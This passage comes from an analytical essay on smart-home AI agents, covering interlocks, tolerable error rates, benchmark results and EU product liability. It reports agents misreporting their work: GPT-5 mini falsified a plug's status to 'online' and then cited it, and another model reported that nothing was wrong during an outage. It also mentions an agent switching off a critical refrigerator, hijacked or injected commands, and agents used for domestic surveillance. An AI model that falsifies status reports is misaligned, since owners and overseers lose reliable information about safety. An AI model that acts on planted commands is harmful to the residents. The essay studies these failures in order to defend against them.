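In the earlier example, an oven's own faults caused one unprotected overheating in 10,000 oven-years, or 0.0001 a year per oven. Suppose we allow the agent to cause as many again. The cut-out fails 1% of the times it is needed, so the agent can send each oven at most 0.0001 ÷ 0.01 = 0.01 dangerous commands a year, or one a century. If it sends the oven 1,000 commands a year, no more than one in 100,000 can be dangerous.

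Without an interlock, every dangerous command could do harm, so the agent may send only one every 10,000 years, or one in every 10 million commands. That limit is 100 times as strict as the one with an interlock.

| Protection | Chance it fails when needed | Permitted dangerous commands per home | Permitted error rate at 1,000 commands a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-out ten times as reliable | 0.1% | no limit | no limit |
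| Cut-out in the oven example | 1% | 1 in 100 years | 1 in 100,000 |
| Weaker protection | 10% | 1 in 1,000 years | 1 in 1 million |
| None | 100% | 1 in 10,000 years | 1 in 10 million |

The better cut-out removes the limit because harm can't happen more often than the cut-out fails. Ignoring the extra wear from frequent trips, it fails once in 10,000 years, which is the tolerable rate. Testing the ordinary cut-out once a year would not remove the limit, because an agent that errs daily would do the damage the day after the cut-out failed. A better cut-out may well cost a manufacturer less than gathering evidence about a language model.

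Luck also prevents some harm. An agent that unlocks the front door by mistake at 3 am does harm only if somebody tries the handle. If somebody tried it one time in 100, luck would relax the requirement as much as the ordinary cut-out does. But a burglar who sends the unlock command will be standing at the door, so luck, unlike a cut-out, gives no protection against an attack.

With no interlock, one successful hijack a year per 10,000 homes would be enough to reach the tolerable rate, even if the agent made no mistakes of its own. With the ordinary cut-out, it would take one a year per 100 homes.

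Showing that an agent meets such a requirement takes many trials. An agent that errs once in N commands has about a 5% chance of getting through 3N commands without an error, so a tester who wants 95% confidence needs about 3N consecutive error-free commands. That is 300,000 for the oven with a cut-out and 30 million without one. A perfect score on 600 tasks would show only that the error rate is probably below 1 in 200. A service with 100,000 homes would send 300,000 commands in about a day and 30 million in under four months. But without an interlock, residents would discover the errors by being hurt, and the count would have to restart whenever the developer changed the model.

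### Harm within the limits

Even if every interlock worked perfectly, an agent could still harm people with commands that no device has reason to refuse.

Some permitted actions are harmful only in combination. An agent might shut the windows to save heat and later run a powerful kitchen extractor fan to clear a smell. If a wood stove is burning, the fan can pull the stove's exhaust, including carbon monoxide, back down the flue. A pressure switch can stop the fan in time, but someone has to foresee the combination and fit the switch. A home with 30 devices has 435 pairs, so nobody will wire an interlock for each.

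An agent can also do harm by failing to act, for example by not charging a battery that somebody's breathing machine might depend on in a power cut. In *Smart Home Agents Make Capable but Unpredictable Grid Operators*, Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez (2026) put nine medium-sized and large models in charge of simulated devices in a live copy of Home Assistant, then cut the power. In some runs, the agent had four hours' warning and could charge an electric car whose battery would later supply the house. One model ignored the warning and reported that nothing was wrong. Another recommended charging the car but didn't do it, because it wrongly concluded that it had no tool to do so.

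An agent may not know who is at home. If it infers this from residents' phones, it may turn off the heating while a visiting grandmother without a phone sits in the living room. Identifying a speaker is also hard. *OmniSmartHome* (Jung, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models by giving them pictures and sound from a room along with a spoken request. When the request depended on who was speaking, as in "turn off the AC in my room", the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did the right thing 57% of the time, compared with 80% for people. Models that got it wrong often hadn't looked up the household's members, and some chose a device in the room where the speaker was.

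**Bad timing** can turn a sensible action into a nuisance or a danger. A washing machine that starts at 2 am uses cheap electricity but wakes the baby. A command can also arrive late. If the owner asks for the bedroom heater and the network fails, the heater might come on an hour later, after somebody has hung a wet towel over it. *HearthNet* (Haddadi, 2026) demonstrated a system for a home hub that rejects stale or unauthorised commands before they reach a device. Judging when to act unasked is harder than checking a timestamp. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) tested 23 combinations of model and supporting software over several simulated days and found shortcomings in how they took initiative.

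Slow changes are easy to miss. Suppose a bathroom fan runs for 20 minutes after each shower, and an agent told to cut the electricity bill shortens this by a minute a month. A year later the fan runs for eight minutes and there is mould on the ceiling. The platform should compare each new setting with the one a resident last chose, not with last month's, and ask for approval when the difference gets too large.

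**Misleading reports** can stop people from dealing with a problem. In the outage tests, a television's smart plug failed to reconnect. GPT-5 mini sent a message that changed the plug's recorded status to "online", then cited that status as evidence that the plug was working. The false report was harmless for a television, but an owner wrongly told that a heater is off or a smoke alarm is connected has no reason to check. Safety readings should therefore come directly from the device, over a channel the agent can't write to.

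An agent can also help one resident watch or harass another. A controlling partner with the main account could ask it when the other person came home, who visited and how long the visitor stayed. The partner could also have it turn on the lights at night or let the bedroom go cold. Every command would come from an authorised account and stay within the devices' limits. People could do all this before agents existed, but with an agent, one question can replace hours of looking through camera footage.

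Some of the remedies are physical. A camera can have a shutter that slides over the lens, and a light wired so that the camera can't run unless the light is on. Wall switches and thermostat dials should take priority over remote commands. Any adult in the home should be able to cut a device's remote connection without the account holder's permission, and without the app reporting who did it, since the account holder may be the person they fear.

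### Agents in simulated homes

In *SimuHome*, Seo, Yang and colleagues (2025) provide the most useful evidence on scheduling. They built a simulator in which devices gradually change a room's temperature, humidity, light and air quality, and tested 18 agents on 600 tasks. Half the tasks were impossible, for instance because the device didn't exist, and the agent had to explain why. The table gives the success rates of two OpenAI models on the possible tasks.

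| Task | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Report a reading or setting | 98% | 100% |
| Set a named device | 84% | 86% |
| Act on a hint such as "it feels sticky" | 44% | 80% |
| Act at a given time | 50% | 60% |
| Act when another device finishes | 46% | 72% |
| Make two devices finish together | 34% | 56% |

GPT-4.1 scored 44% partly because it dimmed lights gradually and the simulator checked them too soon. With a three-second grace period, the model scored 62%.

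Agents did worse at scheduling partly because they got no feedback. When an agent sends an invalid command directly, the simulator returns an error, and more than 40% of the successful runs with named devices included a recovery from such an error. When an agent schedules a command, the simulator confirms only that it is on the schedule and sends no message if it later fails. Real platforms often work this way, so an instruction to turn a heater off at 11 pm could fail without anyone knowing.

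Agents asked to review their schedules corrected at most 18.5% of failures on one kind of task and none on another. When Seo and colleagues had the system report each failure immediately, agents recovered in 55% to 67% of cases. A device that reports every command it couldn't carry out would give real agents some of this benefit.

Errors on impossible tasks could matter more for safety. When GPT-4.1 was asked to warm a kitchen with a heat pump, but the kitchen had none, it turned on the one in the living room. The same mistake with a portable heater would have turned it on in a room nobody had thought to check.

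*SMH-Bench* (2026) covers larger homes, with up to 135 devices. It has 1,100 tasks, and an agent fails a task if it changes a device it should have left alone. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 85%, the best of the 13 models, but it completed only 64% of the tasks that involved setting up automations. When it received a summary of the whole home in advance instead of looking things up, it reached 71% on automations. These failures matter for interlocks because an automation can repeat the same mistake every day. With the summary, the model's overall success fell from 95% in the simplest homes to 84% in the most complex.

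### Noticing that something is wrong

An agent that is good at following instructions may still be poor at noticing danger. *SmartBench* (Zou, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 4,400 records of device activity, half normal and half with a problem, such as a tap left running or a door unlocked while everyone was out. Some records showed a single moment, and others showed a sequence of events.

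On snapshots, Gemini 3 Pro had the best F1 score, at 79.3%. The F1 score combines the share of alarms that were right with the share of problems found. GPT-5 scored almost the same. It raised false alarms on 5.5% of normal homes, compared with 29.7% for Gemini, but missed almost a third of the problems.

Sequences were much harder. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best F1 score, 67.6%, but it also flagged 78% of the normal sequences. Because half the records contained a problem, a program that always raised the alarm would have scored 66.7%, only 0.9 percentage points lower.

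Problems are rare in a real home, so false alarms would matter more. If one evening in 100 had a real problem, GPT-5's results on sequences would mean about five correct alarms, five missed problems and 220 false alarms over 1,000 evenings, and most people would turn the system off. The test also has weaknesses, since the researchers made the problems by editing normal records and used GPT-5 to write many of those records.

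Agents also seem to handle emergencies much worse than chores. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez, October 2026) tested six models on 25 failures, including power cuts, threats to life and sensors that disagreed. All the models had F1 scores between 33% and 49% with all four prompting methods, while four of the six scored between 77% and 90% on complicated device commands. The emergency scores measure how well an agent's commands match a reference answer, so a sensible but different response may lose marks. With only 25 cases, the margins of error are also too wide to rank the models.

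Models made some dangerous choices in the outage tests. One switched off a refrigerator that its records listed as critical. The researchers also used software to rewrite the agents' instructions to improve their results, which made the instructions longer and more detailed. With the new instructions, Qwen3.8-27B had more battery left when the power returned, but the share of critical demand it met fell from 84% to 62%. A developer who tunes an agent's instructions to save energy might therefore make it less safe, and would find out only by measuring both the energy saved and the critical demand met.

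In *From Ideal to Real* (November 2026), Li, Ban and colleagues simulated one room with six years of real weather data and ten rules, such as that the heater and air conditioner must not run together. The automation alone rarely broke the rules and never broke six of them. When a language model playing a resident adjusted the devices every half hour, violations of every rule increased.

This is a reasonable way to find automations that work only while nobody touches anything, but it is weak evidence about how people behave. The models date from 2023, and their instructions used 1 to mean "on" for most devices but "closed" for windows, which could easily cause errors in a small model. A sample answer for them to imitate gave the temperature as 0 °C in one line and 16 °C in another. Some of the broken rules probably result from model errors rather than from anything a resident would realistically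 do.

### What the scores leave out

Most of these results are out of date. None of the studies tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4. The outage tests included two recent models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B, but neither is among the strongest available. GPT-5.1's gains over GPT-4.1 suggest that today's best agents would score considerably higher. However, GPT-5.1 took more than 100 seconds on some tasks, so a newer model may be accurate but too slow to stop something already going wrong.

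Higher benchmark scores would still not show that an agent meets the permitted error rates above. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time fails 1,000 times in 100,000. Most of those failures would be harmless, such as a wrong fan speed, but the benchmarks count them the same as a dangerous heater setting, so nobody can calculate a rate of dangerous errors from the scores.

A simulated home also contains only what its builders put there. The plug called "living room lamp" has a lamp on it, relays don't weld shut, and no one leaves a tea towel on the hob. Most tests end after one request, so they can't detect a setting that drifts over a year. Even in the live part of the October study, the researchers prudently left out critical devices, so the riskiest commands remain untested. A real-world trial could begin with the agent only proposing commands, while a person compares each proposal with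 what the household wanted.

### Whether interlocks make people careless

People sometimes cancel out a safety improvement by taking more risk. In a 1980s study in Munich, taxis with anti-lock brakes had about as many accidents as taxis without them, apparently because drivers with the better brakes drove more aggressively. Automation can also make people stop paying attention. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver had been looking at a phone, and US investigators criticised Uber for doing too little about such complacency. Uber had also turned off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving.

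Drivers save time by relying on better brakes, but an oven's owner gains little by relying on a cut-out, and many owners don't know it exists. Complacency is a greater danger with local enabling, which protects people only if they check the appliance before pressing the button. After a few hundred meals without incident, many will press the oven's button without opening the door. This is another reason to have the permission lapse when the door opens.

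Makers have more to gain from carelessness, because testing an agent costs money. They may also not know how bad their software is. The Therac-20's interlocks hid a fatal bug for years, and the manufacturer reused the code in a machine without those interlocks. An agent's developer could make the same mistake by testing the agent only on well-protected ovens, then connecting it to smart plugs.

The remedy is to count the demands on the cut-outs. A working cut-out turns an error that might have burned down a kitchen into a harmless event that engineers can record. Without interlocks, there would be no such events to count. In 100,000 ovens of the kind described above, with an agent that errs at exactly the permitted rate, the ovens' own faults and the agent's errors would each trip about 19 cut-outs a week, for a total of 38. If a new model doubled the agent's errors, the total would rise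 to about 58 a week, and engineers could notice within two weeks. Unprotected overheatings would rise from 20 to 30 a year, and it would take at least a year to be reasonably sure that the increase wasn't chance.

The trip count is useful only if the record includes the last few commands and who sent them. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether a welded relay or a confused agent caused the trips. Haddadi's system rightly keeps a timeline that can trace conflicting commands, but the trip counter itself belongs in the device's protective part. GPT-5 mini's false "online" message is reason enough not to let an agent write to the counter. The developer also has to act on the count. A device could pressure the developer to do so by refusing an agent's commands after, say, three trips in a month, until somebody presses a button on the device.

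### Who pays for harm within the limits

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers liable for defective software as well as defective hardware. It replaces a 1985 directive and covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed that date from 9 December.

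Under the directive, an injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand is liable under these rules for injuries, but not for money the agent loses. The directive would therefore cover a burn from scalding water but not a huge electricity bill. Januschewsky (2026) writes in *Neue Produkthaftung* that a manufacturer can also be liable for faulty updates and missing security updates for as long as it controls the software.

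The directive also covers damage to a household's property, and the old €500 threshold for such claims no longer applies. A family could therefore claim for €200 of food that spoiled because a defective agent let the freezer thaw. A supermarket could not make the same claim, because the directive compensates only natural persons.

Suppose an agent starts an oven with a plastic tray inside, and the kitchen catches fire even though the cut-out works. The oven's maker could still be liable. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect, given its foreseeable use and the effect of other products connected to it. A court might well decide that an oven sold for use with AI agents should have required somebody to look inside first. It might also find the agent defective for starting the oven without asking. If both were defective, the family could claim the full amount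 from either company, leaving the two companies to divide the cost between them.

Even if a stranger planted the instruction that made the agent start the oven, the companies would owe full compensation for harm that a defect of theirs helped cause. The family's conduct, such as bridging the cut-out or taping down the enabling button, can reduce the payment.

Proving a defect in a language model is difficult, so the directive lets courts order a company to disclose relevant evidence once a claim looks plausible. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. A record of commands and interlock trips could therefore decide a case, and makers have a financial reason to keep one that nobody can secretly alter.

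These rules don't cover some of the harms an agent can cause within the limits. Being watched through one's own cameras doesn't count as damage in itself, though a medically recognised psychological injury does. The directive also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Someone who builds an agent from free components and lets it run the house may have nobody to claim compensation from for damage those components cause.

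The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the MEP Brando Benifei discusses the gaps this left, including how hard it is to divide responsibility among the companies that contribute to an AI system. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that lawmakers were split in October over whether to bring such rules back.

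National parliaments must also turn the directive into law, and some will be late. Five days before the deadline, Austria's government had not yet sent a bill to parliament, Januschewsky reports, so courts there may keep applying the older law for a while. Even where the new law is in force, many homes will have both old and new products. An oven sold in 2024 stays under the 1985 rules, while an agent first sold in January 2027 comes under the new ones. After a fire, the family might have an easier claim against the company that sold the agent than against the one that built an oven with no enabling button.
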